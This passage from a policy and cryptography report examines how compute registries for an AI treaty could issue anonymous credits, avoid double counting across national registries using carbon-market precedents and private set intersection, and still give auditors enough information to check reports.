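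A compute registry could apply the same rule by refusing further credits once the credits used equal the credits issued. A forger could then not exceed the cap, but could still use up other developers' allowances. If A, B and C all planned to use their full allowances, 600,000 forged credits would leave them 600,000 short in total. The rules should specify in advance who bears that loss.

### Systems without a setup secret

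Anonymous Credit Tokens would be open to forgery if anyone knew how their fixed curve points were related. If A knew a number d for which H1 = d·H3, it could add a credit to a commitment without changing the commitment's value:

c·H1 + r·H3 = (c + 1)·H1 + (r − d)·H3

Schlesinger and Katz prevent this by deriving the points H1 to H4 from a hash of a public text that names the organisation, service, deployment and date. Anyone can repeat the calculation, which leaves nothing to delete. The issuer's private key can still be used for forgery, but the issuer can replace it every year without a ceremony.

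Hash-based proofs also avoid a setup secret. The prover writes out every step of its calculation in a table, encodes the table so that any error affects many entries, and publishes a Merkle root of the result. It then has to open entries at unpredictable positions, which would almost certainly expose an error. These proofs are typically tens or hundreds of kilobytes long, whereas a Zerocash payment takes up less than one kilobyte. The difference hardly matters for a compute registry, because 5,000 reports a year at 200 kilobytes each would take up 1 GB, less than half the space that the chip-hour tags for A's base run need.

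| | Zerocash proofs | Halo 2 | Hash-based proofs | Anonymous Credit Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret that permits forgery | Leftover from the setup | None | None | Issuer's private key |
| Main mathematical basis | Curves with pairings | Curves without pairings | Hash functions | Curves without pairings |
| Could a large quantum computer forge? | Yes | Yes | No known practical way | Yes |

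All four depend on correctly written rules. The audit firm zkSecurity spent a week on Orchard's rules and used the proof checker Lean to write a first version of a formal proof that they match the Zcash specification. The firm says this gives it high confidence, but warns that finding no problem in an area doesn't guarantee that none exists. A compute registry's rules could be shorter than Zcash's, and its designers should have them formally checked before issuing any credits. The proof would show only that the rules match their specification, so it wouldn't catch a specification that leaves fine-tuning out of the count.

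### Choosing algorithms that can be replaced

Anyone who could calculate the issuer's private key from its public key, using a large quantum computer or a mathematical breakthrough, could forge Anonymous Credit Tokens but could not identify who made past transactions.

The connection that carries a payment doesn't have the same protection. Suppose a spy records A's encrypted traffic today and learns to decrypt it in ten years. The spy could find the nullifier in a message from A's network address and look it up in the published list. Developers should therefore use quantum-resistant encryption from the start, as well as a relay.

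The choice of algorithm became more urgent in December 2026. In a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public and say the findings don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. Both plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027.

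The statement doesn't show whether Anonymous Credit Tokens or Zcash's proofs are safe. A new scheme can use NIST's standards for its connections, receipts and public log signatures. But the standards can't replace the whole token protocol, because they cover encryption keys and ordinary signatures, not anonymous credits.

A treaty body should prefer finished standards to recent candidates, because a design intended to resist quantum computers may still be unsafe. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme built for that purpose. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, sees an advantage in the timing because AI is getting good at finding such weaknesses while the world is still choosing its new algorithms.

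It should also plan to replace whatever it chooses. In November 2026, a Zcash development team called Zakura urged users to leave the Sapling pool, whose proofs rely on pairings. According to The Block's *The time to prepare for a cryptographic breakthrough is before it happens* (2026), Zakura considered a practical attack highly speculative. It noted that developers could replace Sapling's proof system and keep its ownership records only if they froze the pool before an attacker exploited it.

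Anonymous Credit Tokens would be harder to repair after a breakthrough that lets attackers forge the issuer's signature. Nobody could tell real tokens from fake ones, and the issuer doesn't know how much each developer has left. A developer could prove its balance by revealing its past spending, but it would lose its anonymity. The same breakthrough could also let a dishonest developer claim someone else's smaller spending as its own.

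A registry built from hashes would avoid much of this. Crapis and Buterin's scheme already uses hashes for its member entries and nullifiers. Adding hash-based proofs and a NIST post-quantum signature for refunds would remove the dependence on elliptic curves. This combination is a suggestion, not a published design, and would need its own security review. The larger proofs would be a minor drawback for a registry with a few thousand reports a year.

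### What two parties could do together

Joint signing and audits work only if the people involved don't collude. The table is for the case where the issuer, registry and verifier are separate organisations. If the issuer also keeps the list of spent credits, as in the single-issuer design, it has the powers of both issuer and registry without having to collude with anyone.

| Party | Powers it holds | With the developer | With the cloud provider | With the issuer | With the registry |
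|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Holds credits and training records, and writes reports | – | – | – | – |
| Cloud provider | Knows its customers and their chip-hours, and files host records | File matching records that hide or exaggerate a run | – | – | – |
| Issuer | Admits developers and signs credits | Create extra credits that look genuine | Match receipts with billing records to identify who paid | – | – |
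| Registry | Keeps the lists of chips, reports and spent credits | Erase a spent credit or list a chip twice | Leave some of the provider's chips off the list | Forge credits and adjust the totals to match | – |
| Verifier | Inspects sites, reads meters and approves reports | Approve a false report | Ignore undeclared work at a site | Combine site visits with payment times to identify reporters | Accept a duplicate report and certify the total |

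## Reconciling several registries

Even if two registries each count every run only once, their combined total can be too high. Suppose developers A and C have their headquarters in country X, while developer B and cloud provider P are in country Y. A trains its base model with 10^26 FLOP on P's chips. B uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP and C uses 4 × 10^25, each on its own chips in its home country.

X's registry records every run by a developer based in X. Y's registry records every run on chips in Y. In units of 10^26 FLOP, they contain:

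| | A's run | B's run | C's run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry X | 1.0 | – | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Registry Y | 1.0 | 0.6 | – | 1.6 |
| Sum of both registries | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| Actual use | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

A treaty body that adds the two registries' totals counts A's run twice, even though neither registry contains a duplicate. Within one country, a rule that only the developer's report counts would prevent this, but here each country has chosen its own rule. If the two countries swapped rules, A's run would appear in neither registry and the sum would be only 1.0 × 10^26.

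The US and the EU came close to such an overlap. As Heim and colleagues describe, the former US order on AI was meant to make American cloud providers report large training runs by foreign customers, while in the EU the developer has the duty to notify. A European developer renting American chips could have appeared in both records if the US rules had still been in force when the EU duty began.

A run on two clouds can cause the same problem. Suppose A rents 60,000 chips from P in Y and 40,000 from another provider in country Z. If Y and Z each record the whole run to check whether the model crosses 10^26 FLOP, they count it twice. If each records only its own part, the total is right, but neither country's records show a model above the threshold.

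Trading credits can also lead to double counting. Suppose country X has a cap of 2,000,000 credits, its developers use 1,400,000, and X sells the other 600,000 to B. B's use puts country Y 600,000 over its own cap, and Y cites the purchase to justify the excess. If X also tells the treaty body that it stayed 600,000 below its cap, both countries have claimed the same unused compute.

### Double issuance, double use and double claiming

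Carbon markets have dealt with these problems for decades and are the best-documented precedent. A carbon credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that a project kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. ICVCM's *Definitions* (2024), a glossary from a council that sets quality standards for these credits, distinguishes three forms of double counting:

- Double issuance means issuing more than one credit for the same reduction. For compute, X and Y might both issue credits for the same chip.
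- Double use means claiming one credit twice. A might spend the same compute credit in X and again in Y.
- Double claiming means that two parties count the same reduction towards their targets, typically a country that reports lower emissions and a buyer that holds the credit. X's sale to B is an example.

ICVCM notes that two credits issued for the same emissions reduction do no harm until someone claims both. A registry that finds the duplicate early can therefore cancel it before it affects any total.

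A's run on P's chips doesn't quite fit any of these categories, because nobody transfers a credit. It is more like two countries both counting the same power station's emissions in their national totals.

### Corresponding adjustments

Article 6 of the Paris Agreement lets countries trade emission reductions and count them towards their climate targets. To prevent double claiming, both sides of a sale must make "corresponding adjustments" to their accounts. The seller adds the amount it sold to its reported emissions, and the buyer subtracts the same amount. *Double counting and the Paris Agreement rulebook* (Schneider, Duan and colleagues, 2019) compares this to a bank transfer, where every entry in one account needs an opposite entry in another.

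Suppose two countries each have a target of 100 million tonnes. One emits 90 million and sells its spare 10 million to the other, which emits 110 million.

| Million tonnes | Seller | Buyer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual emissions | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Reported if only the buyer adjusts | 90 | 100 | 190 |
| Reported if both adjust | 100 | 100 | 200 |

If only the buyer adjusts, 10 million tonnes disappear from the accounts. Adjusting both parties' accounts would also correct the reporting of X's sale of compute credits. X would add 600,000 to its reported use, bringing it to its cap of 2,000,000, and Y would subtract 600,000.

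The timing of entries matters too. Many countries have a target for a single year, such as 2030. Schneider and colleagues warn that such a country could sell reductions every year from 2021 but adjust only for those it sold in 2030. UNFCCC's *Matters relating to Article 6 of the Paris Agreement* (2021), the text behind the rules countries adopted in Glasgow, offers averaging as one solution. A country that sells 50 million tonnes of reductions over ten years adds 5 million tonnes to its emissions count for the target year. A compute treaty could avoid the problem by dating each chip-hour, so that a run lasting from December into January falls partly in each year.

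Countries also disagreed about which sales needed an adjustment. Airlines have a separate UN scheme for offsetting their emissions, and Schneider and colleagues report that Saudi Arabia wanted to keep sales to airlines out of the Article 6 rules. The selling country and the airline could then both have counted the same reduction. The Glasgow text requires an adjustment when a country authorises credits for such uses. A compute treaty would need a similar rule if developers could also use its credits to meet a separate industry pledge.

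### What reviewers found up to 2026

The bookkeeping is simple, but countries have struggled to document it. UN expert teams held their first reviews in October 2024. According to UNFCCC's *Implementation of the guidance on cooperative approaches referred to in Article 6* (2025), the five completed reviews covered Ghana, Guyana, Switzerland, Thailand and Vanuatu. The problems included poor explanations of how countries would track credits and calculate their adjustments. Three countries needed help keeping their reports consistent with those of their trading partners.

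All five of those reports broke at least one disclosure rule, according to Carbon Market Watch's *A tick the box exercise?* (2026), an analysis by a campaign group critical of the system. The reviews took seven months to appear instead of about four weeks. Reviewers aren't allowed to judge whether a country's information is credible, and they can't impose penalties. The group also found that Switzerland completed a purchase of credits from a Ghanaian cookstove project in July 2025, and that nine months later the project's details were on a Swiss website but still not on the UN platform.

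Carbon Market Watch's *Bonn chance* (2026) reports that reviewers found problems with environmental integrity in all of the next eight reviews, and Carbon Pulse's *Pitfalls in Article 6.2 reporting* (2026) confirms that every review up to June 2026 had found inconsistencies. An inconsistency usually means that information was missing or vague, so outsiders often couldn't have ruled out that countries counted reductions twice, though these results don't prove that it happened.

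The software for comparing accounts is also late. ICAT's *Transparency for cooperative approaches under the Paris Agreement* (2026), a guide for governments, describes a system in which countries record transfers in national registries or a shared international one, and send yearly figures to a central database that should detect contradictions automatically. By November 2025, the UN secretariat had finished a tool that checks the format of submissions, but was only beginning work on checks of their substance. It also lacked the money to complete the reporting platform. Only four countries had filed yearly figures by then, according to UNFCCC.

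The first version of the Paris Agreement's international registry opened on 17 November 2026, nearly eleven years after countries adopted the agreement. Báo Mới's *COP31* (2026) reports that links to national registries will come in later versions. A compute treaty should have such links working before it allows any trade, especially because it would also have to match entries without the names that carbon accounts contain.

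### Where the comparison fails

Even when two registries' records of carbon credits match perfectly, the credits may overstate the reduction in emissions. A credit represents the difference between actual emissions and a baseline, which is an estimate of what emissions would have been without the project. If the baseline is too high, the project earns credits for reductions that never happened, and no registry can fix that. UA.News' *COP31 draft decision calls for review of UN carbon market rules* reports that, according to a 2024 study in *Nature Sustainability*, clean-cookstove projects may have received about ten times as many credits as they should have.

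An inspector can count the 100,000 chips in P's data centre without needing a baseline, and each chip supplies at most one chip-hour per hour. Only the FLOP per chip-hour is an estimate. Registries should therefore compare chip-hours first, then convert them to FLOP using one method. Otherwise, if X records A's run as 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP and Y records it as 1.2 × 10^26, deleting X's figure leaves the total 2 × 10^25 higher than deleting Y's.

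A run can also go uncounted under a compute cap, because neither X nor Y wants to count A's run, whereas sellers and buyers of carbon credits both want to claim a reduction. Y might subtract the run as work for a foreign customer while X leaves it out as work on foreign chips. Each country should therefore report its compute imports and exports separately for each trading partner. If Y reports exporting 69 million chip-hours to X and X reports importing none from Y, the treaty body knows that a run is missing, without knowing whose it is.

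### One register of chips

Two countries can count the same chip, even though chips are easy to count. Suppose P bought its 100,000 chips from a company in X. If X never removes them from its national register and Y adds them to its own, both countries can issue credits for them. At 15 credits per chip, issuing credits twice creates 1,500,000 extra credits, enough for 1.5 more runs of A's size.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a global compute registry as part of a system for pausing dangerous AI training. The system would also include identity checks on buyers and a chain of custody for chips that documents every change of owner. They present these as building blocks for a future agreement and acknowledge that the institutions and political support don't yet exist.

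To count chips across borders, the register also needs a single current location for each one. When a chip moves to another country, the register should close the old entry and open the new one in a single step.

States would also have to agree on who may read the register. They could make all of it public, share it among governments, or let each government see only the entries for chips on its territory. The last option reveals the least, but then only the register's operator can check that no chip is listed in two countries.

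A register of chips doesn't show which country has recorded a run. The following four methods can, although their use for AI compute is an idea developed for this report, not a published proposal. The first three rely on the chip-hour tags described earlier: a chip with secret key k produces Hash(k, h) for hour h.

### One shared list

The most direct remedy is for every registry to check new entries against the same list of used tags and spent credits. When A reports its run in X, X's registry adds the run's 69 million tags to the list. When P later files the same run in Y, those tags are already on the list, so Y's registry keeps the filing as a host record and leaves it out of Y's total. X's total is 1.4 × 10^26, Y's is 0.6 × 10^26, and the sum is correct.

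The list shows that the entries overlap, but not which one should count. If P files first, A's report fails. The treaty therefore has to set a priority, such as having a developer's report always replace a provider's.

A shared list also prevents double use, because a credit that A has used in X is no longer valid in Y. The check has to finish before either country accepts the credit, so both depend on the connection. If the connection fails, Y must either stop accepting credits or accept them provisionally and risk having to reverse some entries.

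Anyone who can read the list can see which registry added each batch of tags, when, and how many tags it contained. Members must also trust the list's operators. Even if the states run the list jointly, rivals may object to relying on a system that others could shut them out of.

### The same tags in separate lists

Each country could instead keep its own list, as long as they all calculate tags in exactly the same way. X and Y would then hold identical tags for A's run and could find the overlap by exchanging lists once a month.

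Reconciling registries requires a detailed technical standard. If X's software records hours in local time and Y's uses universal time, the same chip-hour gets two tags and the duplicate goes unnoticed. The carbon system needs a similar standard, and the UN secretariat maintains a list of common terms and codes for countries' reports.

No central operator can block an entry, but each country must trust the others to hand over complete lists. Every registry could make omissions harder by publishing a Merkle root of its list each day, which would expose any later deletion.

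The exchange also reveals more than the overlap, because Y receives all of X's tags, including those for C's run, which has nothing to do with Y. If the tags are sorted into one long list, Y can't tell how many reports they came from. But if Y's government forced P to hand over its chip keys, the government could find the tags of P's chips in X's list and work out which hours X's developers had used.

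The delay matters more for credits than for reports. A duplicate report does little damage in a month, but A could spend the same credits in both countries and finish both runs before anyone compares the lists.

### Why separate identifiers prevent matching

Including the registry's name in the hash would protect A better. A chip would produce Hash(k, h, "X") for X's registry and Hash(k, h, "Y") for Y's. The two tags would look unrelated, so a spy who stole both lists couldn't tell that the tags described the same run.

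The treaty body couldn't tell either. It would find no tags in common and add the two totals to get 3.0 × 10^26. Matching requires a value that is the same in both registries, but anyone with both lists could also use that value to link A's entries. The designers can restrict who sees it.

Letting reporters link their own entries would partly solve this. P could give Y a zero-knowledge proof that its tags come from the same chips and hours as tags already in X's list. Y would then remove the run from its total. P and A have good reason to link their entries if Y would otherwise charge them credits for the run.

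However, voluntary proofs can't stop double use. If credits also had a different nullifier in each country, A could spend the same credit in both X and Y and would have no reason to reveal the connection. A credit that is valid in several countries therefore needs the same nullifier in all of them.

### Private set intersection

Two registries can also find the tags they have in common without showing each other the rest. The technique is called private set intersection, and web browsers use related methods to check passwords against lists of stolen ones. One version works like this:

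1. X and Y each choose a secret number.
2. X turns each of its tags into a point on an elliptic curve, multiplies the point by its secret number and sends the result to Y. Y does the same with its own tags and sends them to X.
3. Each side multiplies the points it received by its own secret number. Y also shuffles X's points before returning them.
4. X compares the two sets. Because the order of multiplication doesn't matter, equal tags have become equal points.

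In a toy version with ordinary numbers that wrap around at 101, suppose registry X holds the tags 12 and 30, and registry Y holds 30 and 55. Each registry multiplies by its own secret number, which is 7 for X and 5 for Y. X sends 84 and 8, which Y multiplies to get 16 and 40. Y sends 49 and 73, which X multiplies to get 40 and 6. The number 40 appears in both sets of results, so the registries share one tag. Since Y shuffled its results, X can't tell which of its two tags is shared.

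If the chips run at 40% of peak speed, X's registry holds 97.2 million tags and Y's holds 111.1 million, of which 69.4 million appear in both. Subtracting the shared tags once from the combined total leaves 138.9 million chip-hours, or 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP. To make the comparison, each country has to do about 208 million multiplications. This would take just under six hours on one processor core doing 10,000 a second, and only minutes on a server with many cores.

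The basic method assumes that both registries follow the rules. Y could leave out some tags to hide an overlap, or add tags for chip-hours that nobody reported to test whether X's developers had used them. Each registry should therefore commit to its list beforehand and prove that it used only tags from accepted reports. The size of the overlap can also reveal an individual developer's usage. If A is the only developer in X that rents abroad, an overlap of 69.4 million chip-hours must be A's.

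With more than two registries, subtracting the overlap between each pair can remove a run from the total. Suppose X, Y and Z all record A's entire run. Adding the registries counts it three times, and subtracting one overlap for each of the three pairs brings the count to zero. The registries can prevent this by passing every list through every country, so that each tag is multiplied by all the secret numbers. The treaty body then counts each distinct result once.

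### Cancelling before issuing

When credits move abroad, the first country can cancel them before the second issues replacements. Carbon markets already do this. ICVCM lists re-issuing a credit under a different programme as an accepted reason for cancelling it.

Suppose Y requires its own credits for every run on its territory and the treaty counts each run where the developer spends the credits. A holds 1,500,000 credits from X and needs 1,000,000 in Y:

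1. A spends 1,000,000 credits in X and marks the payment as a transfer to Y.
2. X adds the token's nullifier to its list and signs a receipt with a unique number, the amount and the destination.
3. A gives the receipt to Y. Y checks that it hasn't seen the number before, then issues 1,000,000 new credits.
4. A spends those credits on its run in Y.

X records the 1,000,000 credits as transferred, not used, so its total use is C's 0.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Y's total use is 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and the sum is again 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP. X's cap falls from 2,000,000 credits to 1,000,000 and Y's rises by 1,000,000, which has the same effect as a corresponding adjustment.

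X cancels its credits before Y issues new ones because, if Y went first and the connection then failed, A would have valid credits in both countries. A failure after X cancels leaves A temporarily short, but A can present the receipt again later. Naming the destination on the receipt stops A from also using it in Z.

X and Y both learn the amount and time of the transfer. They don't need to learn that the transfer was A's, because Y can issue credits to whoever presents a valid receipt. But Y has to trust X not to sign receipts for credits that never existed. A turnstile like Zcash's limits this risk, since Y can refuse any transfer that would take X's total above its cap.

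### Choosing between the four

| Method | What others learn | Whom members must trust | When duplicates show |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared list | Size, time and country of each entry | The list's operators | Before acceptance |
| Same tags in separate lists | Every tag in the other registry | Each registry to hand over its full list | At the next comparison |
| Private set intersection | The number of shared tags and the length of each list | Each registry to enter its true list | At the next comparison |
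| Cancelling before issuing | Amount and time of each transfer | The first registry to cancel the credits | Before the new credits exist |

Credits and reports need different methods. Cancelling a credit in one country's registry before issuing it in another's works well because it prevents double use and needs only a short exchange between the two countries. If each credit is valid in only one country at a time, members don't need a shared list of spent credits.

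A single country's registry can't detect when a developer and a provider report the same run in two different countries. Private set intersection reveals the least information when registries check for these duplicates, and finding them a month late does little harm. A shared list is simpler and would be the better choice for allies willing to run one together.

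## Giving auditors enough to work with

Registries can remove every duplicate and still hold false figures, so someone has to examine the entries themselves. *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (South, 2025) distinguishes verifiability, which means being able to confirm a claim, from auditability, which means being able to trace what happened, correct it and hold the responsible party to account. Zero-knowledge proofs help with verifiability, but they don't show an auditor who is responsible.

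### What auditors lose without names

Suppose A files a named, itemised report on its base run and two derivatives, with the dates, site, chip-hours and method of calculation for each. An auditor can compare it with A's earlier reports. If A trained at an MFU of 40% last year and reports 28% this year on the same chips, it may be hiding other work in the difference. Both figures would look ordinary among unlinked reports from several developers. The auditor would also notice if A's runs began to appear under a foreign subsidiary. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) reports that AI providers increasingly arrange their operations to exploit differences between countries' rules, although the broad scope of the EU's AI Act limits this.

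An auditor who knows a developer's name can also ask it questions. Providers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested each model and give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page. The office has to know who the developer is to make that request.

Corrections and penalties also depend on knowing who filed a report. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer that learns more about a safety incident can amend its report, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each violation. These rules don't cover compute totals, but a compute law would need equivalents. An auditor who finds a mistake in an anonymous report has nobody to notify. The only penalties available are cancelling the report or its credits, or keeping a deposit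 the reporter has already paid.

| Check | Named but confidential | Permanent code number | Unlinkable reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a developer over time | Yes | Yes, under the code | No |
| Question an estimate | Yes | Yes, by messages to the code | Only if the report includes a reply key |
| Correct an error | Either side can start | Either side can start | The reporter can, with a correction code |
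| Impose a penalty | Fine, lawsuit or ban | Suspend the code and its credits | Cancel the report or take a deposit |

The reply key in the table was constructed for this report and does not come from a published proposal. A would create a new public key for each report and include it in the report. The auditor would encrypt a question with that key and post it on a public board, where A could read it through a relay and post a signed answer. A could also ignore the question, so the rules would have to penalize silence, for example by counting the run at the highest plausible figure.

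Anonymity can also hurt the reporter. In the forum discussion of Crapis and Buterin's scheme, the former Hugging Face engineer pointed out that an anonymous user can't dispute a charge without giving up anonymity. If a verifier refunds A 150,000 credits when A expected 200,000, A's best evidence is the meter records, which identify the site.

### How few candidates there are

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five leading developers was using at the end of 2025, expressed as an equivalent number of NVIDIA H100 chips.

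| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Any of the five could have carried out a run the size of A's. Even SpaceXAI, with the smallest fleet, could have finished it in less than five days by using every chip at 40% of peak speed. The explorer covers only American developers so far, so the true number of candidates is higher.

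Suppose there are six, A to F, and a registry publishes an anonymous report of a 10^26 FLOP run that took place entirely in June. The run used 69 million chip-hours, so it needed at least 96,000 chips working all month.

| Developer | What outsiders know | Could the report be theirs? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Rents 100,000 chips from P | Yes |
| B | Has 50,000 chips | No, too few |
| C | Has 200,000 chips, but no working cooling until July | No, too late |
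| D | Has 150,000 chips, all busy with a larger run from March to September | Probably not |
| E | Has 60,000 chips | No, too few |
| F | Has 120,000 chips | Yes |

The public can narrow the list to A and F. F knows it didn't file the report, so it can conclude that A did. If A then releases a new model in July and F doesn't, everyone else can guess that A filed the report.

Outsiders can already gather much of this information. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that large sites are hard to hide because their cooling equipment is massive. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) describes how researchers estimate a site's power from satellite images, permits and company statements. It finds that about 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An error of that size wouldn't change the result for B or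 E in the example, since 1.4 times either one's chip count is still below 96,000.

The size of a training run can identify a model. A list by Epoch AI from about mid-2025 put xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and no other model with a numerical estimate came within a factor of three. An anonymous entry of that size would have pointed to xAI, although the list also included several models whose compute Epoch couldn't estimate. When Epoch inferred compute from test scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

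Very large sites offer some anonymity. The fifth-largest AI data centre by compute has the equivalent of 769,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI, so a run like A's would occupy only about an eighth of it, and several customers may share such a site. A larger run is easier to identify because fewer developers have enough compute for it. Training with 7 × 10^26 FLOP in 30 days takes about 675,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed. OpenAI used roughly half its compute for research and training in 2025. If the other four developers could also spare half, only OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have had enough by the median estimates. The ranges are too wide to exclude Anthropic or Meta, partly because developers rarely disclose which chips they have, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes. A rival with inside knowledge may know whether either had enough.

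The number of developers that could be behind a 10^26 run should grow. Epoch AI warns that regulators who use a fixed compute threshold will have to cope with many qualifying models. This growth helps developers near the threshold stay anonymous, but there will still be few candidates for the largest runs. There are also few cloud providers that file host records, since five companies owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

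### Bands, batches and equal units

Statistical offices face the same problem when they publish the total turnover of an industry with few companies. The sdcTools guide to protecting such statistics, *Magnitude tabular data*, says that offices usually require at least three contributors to a total, because if there were only two, each could subtract its own figure to find the other's. *Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (1994) quotes a US rule that also requires each contributor to supply less than 60% of the total.

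Three contributors may still be too few if one of them is tiny. The guide recommends treating a total X as unsafe if

X − x₁ − x₂ < (p / 100) · x₁

where x₁ and x₂ are the two largest contributions and p is a percentage that the office keeps secret. Suppose A used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, B 0.6 × 10^26 and C 0.4 × 10^26. B subtracts its own figure from the total of 2.2 × 10^26 and learns that A used at most 1.6 × 10^26, which is 33% too high. If C had used only 0.05 × 10^26, B's upper limit for A would be 1.25 × 10^26, just 4% too high. With p set at 10, a treaty body could publish the first total but not the second. It would also have to avoid giving the second away by publishing an annual total and every other month's figure.

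These rules assume that the office knows who contributed. If reports can't be linked to each other, A's base run and two derivatives look like the work of three developers, and a total made up entirely of A's compute would pass the minimum of three. The registry could require a value that stays the same for each developer within one publication period, but this would link A's reports during that period.

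Other remedies change what each report contains or when it appears. With size bands, A would report only that its run used between 1 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A registry that counted every run in this band as 1.4 × 10^26 could overstate one run by about 40% and understate another by 30%. Under a cap, the registry would have to count each run as the full 2 × 10^26 to avoid undercounting. If the runs in the band were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, it would count 39% more compute than developers used. The former Hugging Face engineer proposed fixed price classes for AI services and estimated a similar extra cost of 20% to 40%. A band from 1 to 1.2 × 10^26 would cut the excess to 9%, but fewer reports would fall within it.

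Bands remove the exact figures that might help a regulator tell two runs apart, so the scheme would have to rely on chip-hour tags to find duplicates. Because the number of tags reveals a run's size, A would also have to add filler tags until its report had as many tags as the largest run in the band would have, about 139 million. It would need to prove that the fillers weren't hiding real chip-hours.

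Batched publication blurs the date instead. If the registry publishes all the reports from April to June at once in random order, A's run could have lasted up to 91 days, which would have required only 32,000 chips. B and E become candidates again, and the total remains exact. The registry should still check each report for duplicates on arrival, but outsiders can't repeat the check until the batch appears. Each batch also needs several honest reporters. If the registry publishes after every ten reports and F files nine small ones, F can pick out the remaining report.

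A could also split its run into 100 reports of 10^24 FLOP, so that every report in the registry looks the same. Rounding up to a whole unit adds at most 10^24 FLOP per run, or 1% for A's base run. Tags still expose duplicates because each chip-hour can belong to only one unit. However, the regulator can no longer see that a single model crossed 10^26 FLOP, and an auditor who opens one unit sees only a hundredth of the run. A would also have to file the units at random times, since 100 reports filed in one afternoon would obviously come from the same run.

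### Opening part of a report

Auditors sometimes need to see the information behind an anonymous report. Any method of showing it to them faces what Bluemke and colleagues call the copy problem: normally, no technical limit stops people from passing on information they have received.

**Viewing keys.** A Zcash user can give someone a viewing key, which lets them read the user's payments but not spend the coins. A could give an auditor a similar key to all its compute reports for one year, which would restore most of the checks that a named report allows. The auditor could leak the key or sell it to a rival, but using a separate key for each year limits this danger. A regulator could also demand keys from everyone, ending anonymity without changing the protocol. A developer could cheat by registering twice and handing over only one key, although ownership checks limit this risk.

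**Random openings.** Each report could contain a commitment to its details, such as the site, dates and training record. After the deadline, the auditor would choose some reports at random, and their owners would open the commitments. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) describes a related system for auditing machine learning on secret data. It issues short receipts during training and use, so nobody can substitute different data in a later audit. It also rejects audit requests that don't match a real prediction and identifies any participant who blocks an audit.

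A compute scheme could adopt the receipts, but knowing which report someone refuses to open doesn't reveal who owns it. The registry would therefore have to cancel such reports and keep their credits. An auditor could pretend to choose at random while targeting A, so the choice should depend on a public lottery or on random numbers that several states supply.

**Joint unmasking.** A could include its encrypted name in each report, with a proof that the name matches its registration. Several bodies would hold shares of the decryption key, as in the shared signing described earlier. Bluemke and colleagues suggest this kind of joint control for access to sensitive models. As with shared signing, states could secretly unmask every reporter if enough of them colluded, or protect a favoured company if enough refused to help decrypt its name. Decryption may leave no trace, so dishonest states could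 ignore a rule requiring them to log each request.

With an RLN, reusing a ticket automatically reveals the reporter's key, so no official has to decide whom to expose. But a thief who copied A's key could reuse a ticket on purpose to unmask A, and faulty software could do so by accident. Auditors can use this method only to investigate reuse.

### The chance of finding a duplicate by sampling

Suppose a registry without chip-hour tags receives 200 reports in a year, and two of them describe the joint run by A and B. An auditor opens n reports at random. If the auditor can recognise the duplicate only by comparing both copies, the chance of finding it is

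n(n − 1) / (200 × 199)

One copy may be enough if it names the partners, because the auditor can then ask B whether it also reported the run. The chance of opening at least one copy is

1 − (200 − n)(199 − n) / (200 × 199)

| Reports opened | Chance if both copies are needed | Chance if one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 19% |
| 50 | 6% | 44% |
| 100 | 25% | 75% |
| 155 | 60% | 95% |

A small sample is a poor way to find a single duplicate, but it works better when duplicates are common. If ten runs were each reported twice, and opening one copy were enough to reveal the duplication, opening 20 reports would find at least one duplicate with a probability of 89%. Reports should name partners and sites inside their commitments so that auditors can recognize a duplicate from one copy.

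Sampling also reduces privacy more than the sample size suggests. If a developer files 20 of the 200 reports, there is the same 89% chance that the auditor opens at least one of them. The developer's other reports stay unlinked, but the auditor then knows one of its sites and can look for similar runs. Opening every report above 10^26 FLOP would catch the most damaging duplicates, but it would expose the developers who already have the least anonymity. Where chip-hour tags exist, the registry can find exact duplicates without opening any reports, so auditors can use their samples to look for false estimates and work at undeclared sites.

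### Leaks outside the cryptography

Even a perfect proof doesn't keep A anonymous if A sends it from its own office network. A relay hides the address, but the relay's operator may keep records, and someone who watches both ends can match the messages by time and size. If a report arrives an hour after P's meters show that a large run has ended, it probably describes that run.

The former Hugging Face engineer gave examples from AI services, where the server can record much more than a payment. The length of the answer, the delay before it starts and the speed of generation vary with the user's work. Given many requests, software could use these differences to group the ones from the same user, even if every nullifier were unlinkable. In one documented flaw, differences in response time showed with almost perfect accuracy whether two requests began with the same text.

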